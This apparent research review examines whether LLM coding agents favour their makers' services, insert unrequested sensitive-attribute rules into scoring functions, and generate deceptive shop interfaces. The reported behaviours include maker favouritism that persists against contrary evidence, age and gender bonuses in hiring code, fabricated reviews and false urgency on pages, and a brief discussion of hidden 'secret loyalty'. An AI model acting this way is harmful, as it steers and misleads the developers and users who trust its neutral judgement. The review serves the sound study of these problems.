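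In the second half of the study, the researchers pointed out the replacement in the Dragonfly case, and 66% of participants then called it unnecessary and 60% said it undermined the user's right to choose. These responses make it more plausible that many people had missed the change, and they come close to meeting the working test for an objective-level change.

### Separating favouritism from popularity

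*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a benchmark that tests directly for vertical integration bias. In each of its 20 scenarios, several companies offer comparable services. The researchers tested ten models tied to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because the two companies are partners. As controls, they tested DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast, whose makers have no known tie to any of these suppliers.

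For each scenario, they calculated:

bias = (model's rate of choosing its maker's services) − (controls' average rate of choosing the same services)

They then averaged over the scenarios, giving more weight to those with more outputs. A program that used two companies' services counted as half a choice for each company.

The controls are needed because any model will often choose a popular supplier. Amazon's Nova Pro chose Amazon in 37.9% of the programs it wrote in response to a single request, but Grok also chose Amazon in 32.3%. The three controls averaged 25.7%, so Nova Pro's bias towards Amazon was 12.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small chose IBM in only 3.2% of its programs, but the controls hardly ever chose IBM, so Granite's bias was small and statistically clear.

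The table shows how often the seven models tested in both settings chose their makers' services, compared with the controls. The biases were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Single request: model vs controls | Bias (points) | Working as an agent: model vs controls | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0% vs 28.2% | +18.8 | 71.4% vs 32.2% | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | 37.9% vs 25.7% | +12.2 | 53.1% vs 22.3% | +30.8 |
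| GPT-5.4 Mini | 35.1% vs 27.2% | +7.9 | 38.1% vs 19.9% | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8% vs 28.2% | −4.5 | 48.5% vs 32.2% | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% vs 27.2% | +0.5 | 26.8% vs 19.9% | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.2% vs 0.3% | 0.0 | 4.4% vs 1.2% | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 3.2% vs 0.2% | +2.9 | 4.0% vs 1.6% | +2.4 |

Six of the ten tied models significantly favoured their makers' products on single requests. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite, significantly disfavoured them. Nova-2 Lite had a bias of −13.8 points and chose Google in 44.7% of its programs. Models from the same company can have opposite biases.

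The result also depends on the choice of controls, because models with no tie to a supplier can still favour one. Mistral, for example, chose Google in 33.7% of its programs and Grok in 18.9%. Catal and colleagues recalculated the biases with every combination of the three controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias on single requests was always positive, but its size is uncertain, ranging from +13.3 to +28.1 points.

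They also calculated a Gini index, which had almost no correlation with vertical integration bias among the tied models (r = −0.015 on single requests). A model can rely heavily on a few suppliers without favouring its maker, so the median Gini index of 0.80 in *The Invisible Hand* is of little use for judging whether models favour their makers.

### What changes when the model works as an agent

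In the agent tests, each model built ten-file projects inside OpenCode, a wrapper that none of the model makers owns. All seven models favoured their makers' services, and for six of them the bias was larger than on single requests.

The increase in bias doesn't always mean that the model chose its maker's services more often. GPT-5.4 chose Microsoft and OpenAI services slightly less often as an agent, 26.8% against 27.7%, but its bias grew because the rate at which the controls chose them fell from 27.2% to 19.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro did choose their makers' services much more often.

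Nova Pro chose Amazon's products 23.3% of the time when it wrote a ten-file project in a single response without tools, and 70.0% of the time when it worked as an agent on the same kind of project from the same plain-language instructions. The number of files therefore doesn't fully explain the shift. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate of choosing its maker's products rose much less, from 37.9% to 43.5%. It is still unclear why working as an agent has such a large effect on some models.

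Some prompts listed suppliers that the agent could use, and these lists also affected its choice. The tested agents chose the model's maker 67.3% of the time when it came first on the list, 30.2% when it came last, and 0.7% when it was left off, although they could still use unlisted suppliers. Whoever writes such a list, in a prompt or a project's rules file, can therefore strongly influence which supplier the agent chooses.

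Early choices also spread through a project. In one logging project, DeepSeek, Grok and Amazon's Nova Pro all used Amazon services to store and search the logs. Nova Pro then used Amazon for four later tasks that any provider could have handled, such as translating log messages, while DeepSeek and Grok switched to other companies.

Across all its projects, when Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, it also chose Google 90.3% of the time in the later, unrelated files. Some of this is sensible, since staying with one supplier means one account and one bill, and the controls do it too. In the scenarios where Flash and all three controls chose Google for the first file, Flash stayed with Google 91.7% of the time and the controls 45.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 48.9%, barely different from that of its controls.

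Catal and colleagues then chose the first supplier themselves for three of the models. Later choices matched the supplier in the first file 78.2% of the time when it was the model's own maker, and 50.3% of the time when it was a competitor. This is stronger evidence of favouritism than the 90.3% figure, because the starting point no longer depended on the model's preference.

VIBench doesn't include Claude, and most of the models it does include now have newer versions. Its prompts also require an outside service, while real agents often avoid that choice by writing the function themselves.

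### The same model with and without its wrapper

*The Quiet Bundling*, published in May 2026, tested Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.3, two products that developers use every day. The study began with a class project in which Claude Code built a "council" of models from five companies and kept making Claude the chairman. The researchers then ran three experiments covering about 3,600 model decisions.

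In the first experiment, the agents graded 25 pieces of Python code with random labels naming Claude, Codex, a human or nobody as the author. Neither agent meaningfully favoured code with its own maker's label, and both slightly preferred code labelled as human-written.

A model could still favour its own unlabelled code because it prefers the style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested this by having models choose between unlabelled solutions. Claude Haiku chose its own over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's more than 63% of the time. Claude seemed to prefer documented code. When only one solution had a built-in description of what it did, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. When the researchers made the surface style uniform, no significant self-preference remained. So a model that judges code may favour work that looks like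 its own even if it has no loyalty to its maker.

The second experiment in *The Quiet Bundling* gave the agents 25 programs that needed to call an AI model, for example to summarise text. When no supplier was specified, Claude Code chose Anthropic's programming kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. The researchers then described the rival's kit as faster and better documented, and cited invented benchmark figures. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's in 88% of runs.

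In the third experiment, the agents designed evaluation systems for areas such as contract arbitration and clinical trials, and had to appoint a model as judge. When they could name any model, both agents almost always chose one from their own maker. The choice of judge matters more for a program's objective than the choice of email service, because the judge determines which answers count as good. When the prompt said that the main rival had proved more reliable on a benchmark, Codex tended to appoint the rival, while Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time.

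The researchers then ran Claude Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's plain API, which sends requests to the model without Claude Code around it.

| Choice by Claude Opus 4.6 | In Claude Code | Through the plain API |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's kit, with a free choice | Over 80% | 22% |
| Anthropic's kit, after praise for OpenAI's | 88% | 16% |
| Claude as judge, after praise for a rival | 92% | 7% |

This is the test suggested earlier for locating a lean, and the lean disappeared when the wrapper was removed. The model was the same, so the wrapper must account for most of the difference. Anyone who tested only the bare model would have concluded that Claude slightly disfavours Anthropic, which is not true of the product that developers use.

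It is less certain which part of the wrapper is responsible. Claude Code gives the model a list of "skills", packaged instructions that it can load when needed, and one of them covers Anthropic's API. The skill's description covers only when to load it and includes no instruction to prefer Anthropic. In one recorded chain of reasoning, though, Claude correctly suspected that the benchmark figures, which were invented, were designed to push it toward OpenAI. It also mentioned the skill, and it chose Anthropic.

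That is a single trace, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In the judge experiment, Claude didn't mention the skill by name. The researchers also removed the whole wrapper, which contains much besides the skill, so the experiment doesn't isolate the skill's effect. Ong and Vikati, in *Every Vendor and Tool We Found Hardcoded in Claude Code*, searched the product's leaked source code and found the names of more than 120 companies, some of them in a security list of 89 approved documentation sites. No one has shown that these names affect what Claude recommends. Repeating the experiment with only the API skill deleted would be a simple test of the leading explanation.

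Vertical integration bias can occur without the maker's wrapper. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro showed it inside OpenCode, which contained no wrapper text from Google or Amazon. Whether Codex's bias comes from its wrapper or from the model itself is unknown, because *The Quiet Bundling* reports no test of GPT-5.3 through the plain API.

### What agents choose when no one names a tool

Amplifying (2026) ran a wider set of tests. The company measures how often coding agents choose its customers' products and advises those customers on how to improve, so it has an interest in showing that agents' choices matter commercially. But it publishes its methods and many of its results, including some that don't flatter its potential customers.

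Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", in four new projects. The agent chose GitHub Actions in 93.8% of its picks for automated building and testing, and Stripe in 91.4% of its picks for payments. Anthropic owns neither, so an assistant can choose one product almost every time even when its maker doesn't own that product. Overall, the agent's most common choice was to write custom code instead of using an outside product, which it did in 12% of its picks. Ong and Vikati repeated the exercise with Claude Fable 5 in July (*What Fable Actually Chooses*, 2026), and the share of custom code rose to 21.4%.

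These preferences can change quickly from one model to the next. In the February survey, LaunchDarkly received 21% of the picks for feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on and off. Amplifying found that Fable 5 never picked it.

*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared how often the two assistants recommended products their makers had bought. OpenAI, which makes Codex, had bought Statsig, a feature-flag service. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, had bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs. Codex recommended Statsig in 27% of 75 responses, while Claude Code mentioned it in 28% but never made it the first choice. Claude Code recommended Bun in 63% of 30 responses, compared with 13% for Codex.

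The gaps are in the direction we would expect from favouritism, but the agents also differ widely on tools that neither company owns. For text messages and notifications, Claude Code chose Twilio 59% of the time and Codex chose it 25% of the time. Since the agents can differ this much when ownership isn't a factor, both of the gaps that match ownership could be due to chance. Bun can also manage a project's software packages, and when Ong and Vikati asked Claude Code for a tool to do that, it chose Bun only 20% of the time, behind two competitors. If Claude Code had a policy of promoting Anthropic's products, it would probably have chosen Bun more often for this task too.

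Most of these tests used new or nearly empty projects, where nothing limits the agent's preferences. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Precedent or Intent?* that existing code can override those preferences. They recorded the agents' default coding conventions, such as whether to write identifiers as numbers or text, then put the agents in projects that consistently did the opposite. The agents followed the project in 359 of 360 trials, although the instructions asked them to respect its conventions. In real open-source projects, a written rule in the agent's instruction file reversed the pattern and raised success from 0 of 120 trials to 117.

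Zhu and colleagues didn't test suppliers, but their result fits the 2% replacement rate in *The Invisible Hand*. This suggests that provider bias mostly affects choices made early in a project. If so, agents' tendency to defer to existing code would protect an established project, but it would also preserve whichever supplier an agent first picked.

### Why a model might prefer its maker

The simplest explanation is that models repeat what is common in their training data. This would explain the choice of Stripe and GitHub Actions, and perhaps the bare Claude model's preference for OpenAI's kit. It would also fit Amplifying's finding that agents choose differently when asked the same questions in English and in Chinese, although developers in China may have good reasons to use other services.

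However, popularity is a poor guide to the details. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. For cloud hosting, the models used Amazon in more than 30% of programs but Microsoft in only 2%. Market share is a rough stand-in for training data, which nobody outside the companies can inspect, and many of Microsoft's customers work in languages other than Python. But Ong and Vikati found something similar within JavaScript, where Claude Code often mentioned Redux, a long-established tool, yet never picked it as its first choice.

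Popularity in public code also can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google so much more often than the controls did, unless Google's training data differs from other companies'. It may well differ, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google could have included many good examples of its own services, deliberately or not. A company has its own documentation and sample code close at hand, so it could create a bias without intending to.

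Product quality is another possible explanation, and agents sometimes respond to it. The software vendor Pinggy describes a test in which agents repeatedly passed over the email service Mailgun after reading about a one-day limit in its free plan. This is weak evidence because the test came from Armature, a company that helps vendors get agents to pick their products. Quality alone can't explain why two models choose different products for the same task.

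A model may write more reliable code for the services it knows best, in which case choosing its maker's service could help the developer. To test this, researchers would have to run the programs and compare how often each supplier's version worked. Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether their programs ran, and VIBench scores only which company's service the code uses.

If a model's choices reflected a considered view of quality, it should favour the same providers when asked directly. Zhang and colleagues had each model rank the providers for a task and compared the ranking with the code it wrote. The two agreed to a statistically significant degree in only 8.1% of cases. Some lists of providers may have been too short for a clear result, but asking a model which provider is best seems an unreliable way to predict which one it will use.

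None of these studies can establish whether the makers intended their assistants to favour their products. Catal and colleagues explicitly warn against reading their results as evidence of intent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite leaned away from their makers' products on single requests, which fits badly with a simple policy of training every model to favour its maker. Someone at Anthropic wrote the text about its API in Claude Code, but may have meant it only to help people who already use that API. Makers also integrate some of their products openly. Amplifying reports that OpenAI's Dots agent uses OpenAI's own platform by default when it builds apps, which is a familiar way to design a product.

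A bias that a company trained in and concealed would be much more serious. It would be a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. The acquisitions offer one way to look for something like this. If Codex began to recommend Statsig only after OpenAI bought it, while other makers' models didn't change, ordinary training data would be a less convincing explanation. Even then, outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to tell whether it had trained the preference in deliberately or had simply added many in-house examples to the training data.

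## Do the scoring functions that models write contain preferences nobody requested?

The weights in a scoring function are usually harder to study than choices of supplier, but programs that score people are an exception. Most people agree that race shouldn't affect how a program ranks job applicants, so any points for race are a mistake that researchers can count. Several groups have asked models to write functions that score people for jobs, university places or medical treatment. They then checked whether the score depended on a sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, gender or age that shouldn't affect the decision. These studies are the most direct evidence so far of what models add to a scoring function without being asked.

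### How FairCoder works

*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that first shows the model a finished example. For hiring, the example is a function that evaluates a doctor. It sets the score to 0, adds at most two points each for medical knowledge, communication, compassion and problem solving, and returns the total. The model then gets the opening lines of a similar function for another occupation and has to write the rest. Those lines include documentation that lists the candidate's attributes, including sensitive ones such as age, in random order.

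Suppose a model returns this function for accountants (an invented example):

```python
def evaluate_accountant(candidate):
    score = 0
    if candidate.certified:
        score += 2
    if candidate.years_experience >= 5:
        score += 2
    elif candidate.years_experience >= 2:
        score += 1
    if candidate.age < 35:
        score += 2
    return score
```

A certified 29-year-old with three years' experience scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. A certified 52-year-old with 20 years' experience scores 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. Without the two-line age rule, which nobody requested, the scores would be 3 and 4, and the 52-year-old would rank higher.

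FairCoder finds such rules with a script that looks for lines mentioning a sensitive attribute and extracts the points each group receives. The script agreed with human reviewers on 96% of 200 samples. The benchmark covers 540 occupations, 320 university majors and 95 medical treatments, with ten responses for each.

Du and colleagues summarise the results with two numbers. The refusal rate, R, is the share of responses that leave the sensitive attribute out. The preference entropy, E, runs from 0, when all the points go to one group, to 1, when every group gets the same. They combine these as:

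FairScore = R + E − R × E

Suppose a model writes ten functions and two of them use gender. If both give a bonus to women, R is 0.8, E is 0 and the FairScore is 0.8. If one favours women and the other favours men by the same amount, E and the FairScore are both 1, even though both functions are unfair. The FairScore is therefore a poor check on a single program, but it is useful for detecting steering, because opposite preferences cancel out and consistent ones lower the score.

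Du and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen. On average, the models used age in 19% of hiring functions. They used parents' income in 36% of admissions functions, but race in only 9%. Most models favoured younger job applicants and students from richer families, and all of them favoured students whose parents had advanced degrees.

Some preferences did not follow familiar prejudices. Most models gave women extra points in both hiring and admissions, and the GPT models sometimes explained that this promoted gender diversity. Nobody had requested this rule, which some employers would welcome and others would object to.

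GPT-4o left race out of essentially all its hiring functions and gender out of 96%, but it used parents' income in 40% of its admissions functions. Du and colleagues describe it as more balanced on income than the other models. However, its refusal rate of 0.60 and FairScore of 0.62 imply an entropy of about 0.05, so when it used income, it must nearly always have given points to the same income group.

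### The code bias score and earlier results

Most other studies report a code bias score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023:

code bias score = biased functions / all functions

Liu and colleagues used leading prompts, such as an unfinished function called "find_disgusting_people". In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used more ordinary prompts for 334 tasks about income, employment and health insurance. In each prompt, they listed some attributes and told the model that it "may choose" among them. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a function that rated people aged 30 to 50 as more employable.

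Huang and colleagues ran each function on pairs of people who differed in one attribute and called the function biased if the results differed. GPT-4-turbo's functions depended on age in 52.1% of tasks and on race in 2.1%. Over five attempts at each task, 84.1% of tasks produced an age-dependent function at least once, but only 18.3% did so every time. Two developers who make the same request could therefore easily get functions that treat age differently.

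Some of what they counted as bias is hard to object to. They treated education as a sensitive attribute, and GPT-4's functions depended on it in 30.5% of tasks. But a function for assessing whether someone is qualified for a job can hardly leave out education.

Ling, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Unveiled*, avoided this problem by marking such attributes as relevant wherever a task needed them. They tested four models on 343 tasks they had written, and the models' code bias scores ranged from 28.34% for CodeLlama to 60.58% for GPT-3.5. One function GPT-3.5 wrote to select people suited to journalism rejected anyone who was transgender.

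When the models' code used race, GPT-3.5's code most often favoured Black people, Google's codechat-bison's favoured white people, and CodeLlama's favoured Asian people. The preference for young job applicants in FairCoder was common across makers, as we would expect of an inherited habit. The racial preferences varied, and may reflect how each company trained its model.

### Does reasoning make the code fairer?

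Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice that a rule is unfair. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on FairCoder's tasks. Four had built-in reasoning that the researchers could switch off or suppress. For the other five, they added "Let's think step-by-step!" to the prompt. The prompts never mentioned fairness.

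Reasoning lowered the average share of biased functions from 64% to 40%. The share fell from 42% to 25% in hiring, from 64% to 37% in admissions and from 81% to 54% in medical treatment. Preference entropy barely changed, so the functions that remained biased were about as lopsided as before.

The code's average quality score also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score came from PyLint, which checks Python code for likely errors and poor style without running it. The table shows six of the nine models.

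| Model | Biased functions, without → with reasoning | Code quality, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 80% → 18% | 0.80 → 0.27 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 78% → 21% | 0.47 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56% → 7% | 0.83 → 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 56% → 36% | 0.73 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% → 59% | 0.63 → 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% → 64% | 0.81 → 0.82 |

The first four models had the largest drops in both bias and quality. Across the other five, the average share of biased functions fell only from 61% to 56%. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifted the models' focus to fairness at the expense of correct code. But the drop in bias could also come from how it was measured. The script calls a function biased only if it finds a scoring rule that uses a sensitive attribute, so a broken or unfinished function counts as fair. If reasoning led some models to write more of those, the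 bias rate would fall even if their judgement hadn't improved.

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) counted only programs that ran, and found nearly the opposite. The researchers told the four older models from *Bias Unveiled* to think step by step and "ensure fairness". GPT-3.5's code bias score rose from 60.58% to 72.65%, and codechat-bison's from 40.06% to 55.51%. Claude 3 Haiku's score hardly changed with this instruction, but rose from 36.33% to 48.78% when the prompt also described the model as a "fair and impartial code developer". Only CodeLlama improved, by about three points. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, so both could be right, but reasoning doesn't look like a dependable remedy.

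Models can also write unfair code after reasoning about fairness. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the model's reasoning included a reminder to be cautious about bias, but the rule it then wrote gave an extra point to applicants who were male or belonged to a minority.

The exact rates call for some caution because they differ between studies. In Du and colleagues' tests, CodeLlama-7B used gender in 26% of hiring functions, race in 21% and age in 7%. Those rates would total only 54% even if no function used more than one of these attributes. Sun and colleagues, using the same benchmark, found bias in 79% of the hiring functions that the model wrote without reasoning. It is therefore safer to compare rates within a study than between studies.

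### What the remedies cost

Sun and colleagues also compared three remedies on five of their models. With reasoning but no remedy, 56% of functions were biased and code quality averaged 0.77.

| Remedy | Biased functions | Code quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 0.77 |
| Instruction to avoid bias, with examples | 20% | 0.55 |
| Instruction to avoid bias, with step-by-step reasoning | 19% | 0.69 |
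| Detecting and rewriting biased reasoning | 9% | 0.76 |

The researchers developed the last remedy, ProbeDebias, themselves. A small detector flags reasoning that relies on a sensitive attribute, a second model rewrites that reasoning, and the first model then writes its code from the new version. This worked well on FairCoder's tasks, with almost no loss of quality. But on 32 tasks from *Bias Unveiled*, it reduced the share of biased programs only from 60.0% to 54.4%. With 320 programs in each condition, a difference that small could be due to chance.

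Rabbi and colleagues tried a similar idea with GPT-3.5. Before the model writes any code, a separate agent identifies the inputs that the task explicitly requires and rules out the rest. Other agents then review the code and repair it. Bias fell by 65.1% compared with a single agent, while the correctness score rose from 75.80% to 83.97%. Part of that rise reflects the drop in bias, because leaving out sensitive attributes also raises the correctness score.

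In a different multi-agent setup, giving every agent a fairness instruction worked worse than giving it to none of them. Rabbi and colleagues suspect that no agent deals with fairness when all of them are responsible for it.

Neither PyLint nor this correctness score measures whether a function picks good candidates, so a remedy could make the scoring less sensible and still do well on both.

### Does listing an attribute invite its use?

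All these prompts name the sensitive attributes, and a model could reasonably take that as a request to use them. FairCoder's hiring example also awards points for every attribute in its documentation, so a model that copies the pattern will score age and race too. This probably inflates the rates, but it can't explain why GPT-4o followed the pattern so much more often for parents' income than for race.

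In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) tested how much the prompt affects bias in generated code. They had GPT-4o write functions to judge credit risk, predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, or predict whether a defendant would reoffend. They generated 100 functions for each prompt and ran them on real records, changing one attribute at a time. They counted a function as biased if the change altered the outcome for more than 10% of people, a threshold they chose by judgement.

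When the prompt told GPT-4o to use every listed attribute, 62% of its credit functions were biased by sex, compared with 21% when it could choose from the list. A third prompt asked the model which attributes it would use before showing it the list. A fourth also explained what a protected attribute is and named the one to protect.

| Task and attribute | Choose from the list | Suggest attributes, then see the list | Told which attribute is protected |
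|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk: sex | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Income: age | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| Income: sex | 78% | 36% | 0% |
| Income: race | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Income: marital status | 93% | 87% | 0% |
| Reoffending: age | 82% | 86% | 0% |
| Reoffending: sex | 74% | 58% | 0% |
| Reoffending: race | 7% | 80% | 0% |

The objection holds up well for sex in credit decisions, since the bias nearly vanished when the model thought about the task before seeing the list. Age and marital status mattered almost as much as before. The jump for race in the reoffending task, from 7% to 80%, has no obvious explanation. When Gemini chose from the list, its results resembled GPT-4o's, with 32% of its credit functions biased by sex.

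The income task is a weak test of unrequested preferences. Age helps predict what people earn, so a function that uses it to guess someone's salary isn't necessarily favouring anyone. The credit task is a stronger test because a lender would act on the result.

Naming the protected attribute removed the measured bias completely, but only someone who already knows what to protect can give that instruction. The instruction also doesn't always work so well. When Huang and colleagues listed the protected attributes and told GPT-4 to avoid bias, its overall code bias score fell only from 59.88% to 36.23%. With the best prompt, the score fell to 4.79%, but only after GPT-4 received feedback from the bias tests.

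Chen and colleagues also tried worked examples that explained which attributes to avoid. These cut age bias in the income task from 99% to 6% and eliminated sex bias in all three tasks. The researchers didn't measure whether the functions became less accurate or the code got worse.

The order in which attributes are listed can also affect how often a model writes biased functions. When Sun and colleagues moved the sensitive attributes to the end of the list, the share of biased functions fell from 50.4% to 43.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed for Qwen3-8B.

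These tests measured what models do with attributes they are shown. None checked whether a model asked only to score applicants would bring in race or age by itself. The situation they tested is still realistic, because a coding agent in an existing project can read the database's column names, and a table of applicants may well include date of birth and gender.

### When the model chooses what a program learns from

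Many scoring systems learn from past records to predict an outcome, rather than following handwritten rules. The developer chooses their features, the columns of data they learn from. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) had nine open models and GPT-5 Mini write such programs for seven tasks, including credit scoring and predicting employees' performance. Each prompt listed the available attributes and let the model choose which to use.

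The models included a given sensitive attribute as a feature about 88% of the time. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest rate, at 71.2%. When the models had to solve the same tasks with handwritten conditions, as in the earlier studies, the overall rate was about 59%.

Bui and colleagues also added three useless attributes to every list: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. Llama 3.3 70B used 89.1% of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0% of the useless ones. This is the best evidence that models don't use an attribute just because it is listed. The models seem to have kept the attributes that looked predictive, including race.

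Longer attribute lists made a difference only to handwritten rules. In a task about predicting crime rates, Llama 3.3 70B used sensitive attributes in 90% of its handwritten rules when the list contained five other attributes, but in only 20% when it contained 90 others. For programs that learned from data, the rate barely changed, from 95% to 93%.

General instructions to avoid bias did little in either setting. Explicitly banning sensitive attributes and having the models reason step by step worked best, but the models still used more of these attributes in programs that learned from data than in the other kind. The models were about equally good at spotting sensitive attributes in both kinds of code, so a failure to recognize them doesn't explain the difference.

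This habit differs from the age rule in the accountant example because a model that includes age as a feature leaves the program to learn from the records whom to favour. If past managers preferred young employees, the program will probably learn to do the same. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that such a program may not discriminate, and that one without race can still discriminate through a stand-in such as a postcode. Some of the choices are also defensible, such as using age to predict insurance charges. The 88% is best understood as how often models make a risky choice by default.

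The most likely source of these preferences is ordinary programming practice. Several of the tasks came from well-known public datasets, and someone writing a tutorial on accurate prediction has little reason to leave out a column that improves accuracy. If so, the models are repeating what programmers commonly do, which could still conflict with what a particular lender or employer wants.

### Scoring functions with no protected attribute

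All these methods require an attribute that should not affect the result, and a shop's product ranking usually has no such attribute. None of these studies tested product rankings or social media feeds. Huang and colleagues included some tasks that set a price, such as an annual insurance fee, but they checked only whether the result depended on attributes like age and region.

The studies also don't cover most of what is in the functions they do examine. In FairCoder's example for university admissions, a grade average of at least 3.5 earns two points, and so do strong recommendation letters. A university that gave grades more weight would admit different students. A model makes many such choices when it writes a scoring function, and FairCoder's script checks only those involving a sensitive attribute.

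With a few changes, FairCoder's design could work for products. Researchers could show a model a neutral function that scores one kind of product, ask for functions that score hundreds of other kinds, and include profit margin and paid sponsorship among the listed attributes. They could then look for consistent differences in how the functions weight the attributes, either between models or between requests that name different beneficiaries.

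The results so far give some reason to expect such differences. Du and colleagues found that models were more careful with race and gender in hiring, which researchers have studied heavily, than with age or family income. Profit margin has received even less attention in this research, so models may have learned little caution about using it.

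## Do interfaces written by models push users toward the seller's goals?

A shop can raise its profits by changing its interface as well as its ranking function. For example, it can make the "Buy" button much larger than the link beside it, or tick the newsletter box by default. An interface that pushes people toward choices they wouldn't otherwise make is called a deceptive design, or dark pattern. Two groups of researchers have counted these designs in shop pages that models wrote, and a third has checked how models handle personal data in phone apps.

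### Why a default is part of the objective

A default is the option that applies unless the user chooses another. Suppose 10% of a shop's customers want the newsletter enough to tick an empty box, 10% dislike newsletters enough to clear a ticked one, and the other 80% leave the box as they find it. Then 10% of customers sign up if the box starts empty, and 90% sign up if it starts ticked. Customers are free to choose in both cases, but changing a single word in the page's code changes the result for 80% of them.

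These numbers are invented, but research has found this effect. *Senseful Consense* (2026), a study of cookie banners, cites earlier work showing that design features such as preselected choices and highlighted "accept" buttons significantly influenced what people agreed to.

Developers often keep defaults too. Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, analysed 9,875 popular Android apps. Android backs up an app's data automatically unless the developer restricts this, and the developers of 4,345 of the apps (44%) had kept that default. Some of them presumably wanted full backups and would have chosen them anyway.

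### The shoe shop experiment

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, had 20 people build web pages for an invented shoe company using the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o. Half made a product page with the goal of getting more customers to prefer the company's own shoe, "The Schu". The other half made a checkout page with the goal of getting more customers to sign up for a newsletter. Each person asked for a first version and then, in two more rounds, for changes that would serve that goal.

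To keep the requests neutral, the researchers excluded anyone who mentioned a specific design element, such as a button or a colour, told the model to highlight or move something, or used words like "force". The participants supplied the business goal, and the model chose how to reach it.

Of the 20 first versions, 14 contained no deceptive designs. All 20 final versions contained at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The most common were discounts (18 times) and visual tricks that made one option stand out (17 times). Testimonials and limited-time offers, with details the model had made up, appeared 11 times each. A pre-ticked newsletter sign-up hidden inside a longer process appeared four times.

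No comparison group asked for two rounds of changes without a sales goal, so some of the increase could have come from revising the page. The count also includes some mild designs that are much easier to defend than invented customer reviews. For example, placing The Schu first on the page counted as deceptive, although the participants had asked for a page that favoured it and most shops promote their own products.

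ChatGPT mentioned no possible problems in 16 of the 20 conversations that Krauß and colleagues examined. Its clearest warning was that ticking the newsletter box in advance, which it had suggested itself, "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". In another conversation, it advised replacing the invented reviews with real customer feedback "if available".

Most participants (17) were satisfied or very satisfied with the design. When the researchers asked about its morality, nine rated it positively, five neutrally and six negatively. Only four of those six objected to something specific, such as fake reviews or false urgency. Seventeen said the person who wrote the prompts should be responsible for any consequences. The shop was fictional, though, and people might be more careful with a real one.

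The researchers then gave the prompts from five of the conversations to Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's final pages contained two to six deceptive designs each and Gemini's contained zero to two, compared with one to nine in GPT-4o's. These counts don't show that GPT-4o was the worst, because the researchers had picked three of the five conversations for their unusually high counts, and Gemini sometimes described changes without making them. Claude once explicitly warned about ethics and the law, but the same reply provided what it called "several aggressive tactics".

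### What models build when nobody mentions sales

The participants in the shoe shop experiment had asked for more sales or sign-ups. *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without such a request. The researchers used LLMs to generate 312 shop components, such as search bars and shopping carts, and varied whose interests the prompt emphasised. Over a third of the components contained a deceptive design, and the share didn't differ by a statistically significant amount between prompts.

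Their larger study, *Deception at Scale* (2026), covers 1,296 components in two experiments. In the first, they asked DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 15 kinds of component. The system prompt emphasised the user's interests, the business's interests or neither. They generated each combination six times, which gave 4 × 15 × 3 × 6 = 1,080 components.

Four people with backgrounds in interaction design used a published classification to look for deceptive designs. They disagreed often at first and had to refine their criteria. For the final count, they kept only designs that at least two of them had identified in the same component.

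Of the 1,080 components, 55.8% contained at least one deceptive design and 30.6% contained two or more. The table shows the five broad strategies in the classification.

| Strategy | Example from the generated components | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | A red button meant to create urgency | 671 |
| Forced action | A sign-up box that users can't dismiss | 167 |
| Social engineering | A warning about lost benefits when a member tries to cancel | 149 |
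| Sneaking | A high rating that leaves out the number of reviews | 37 |
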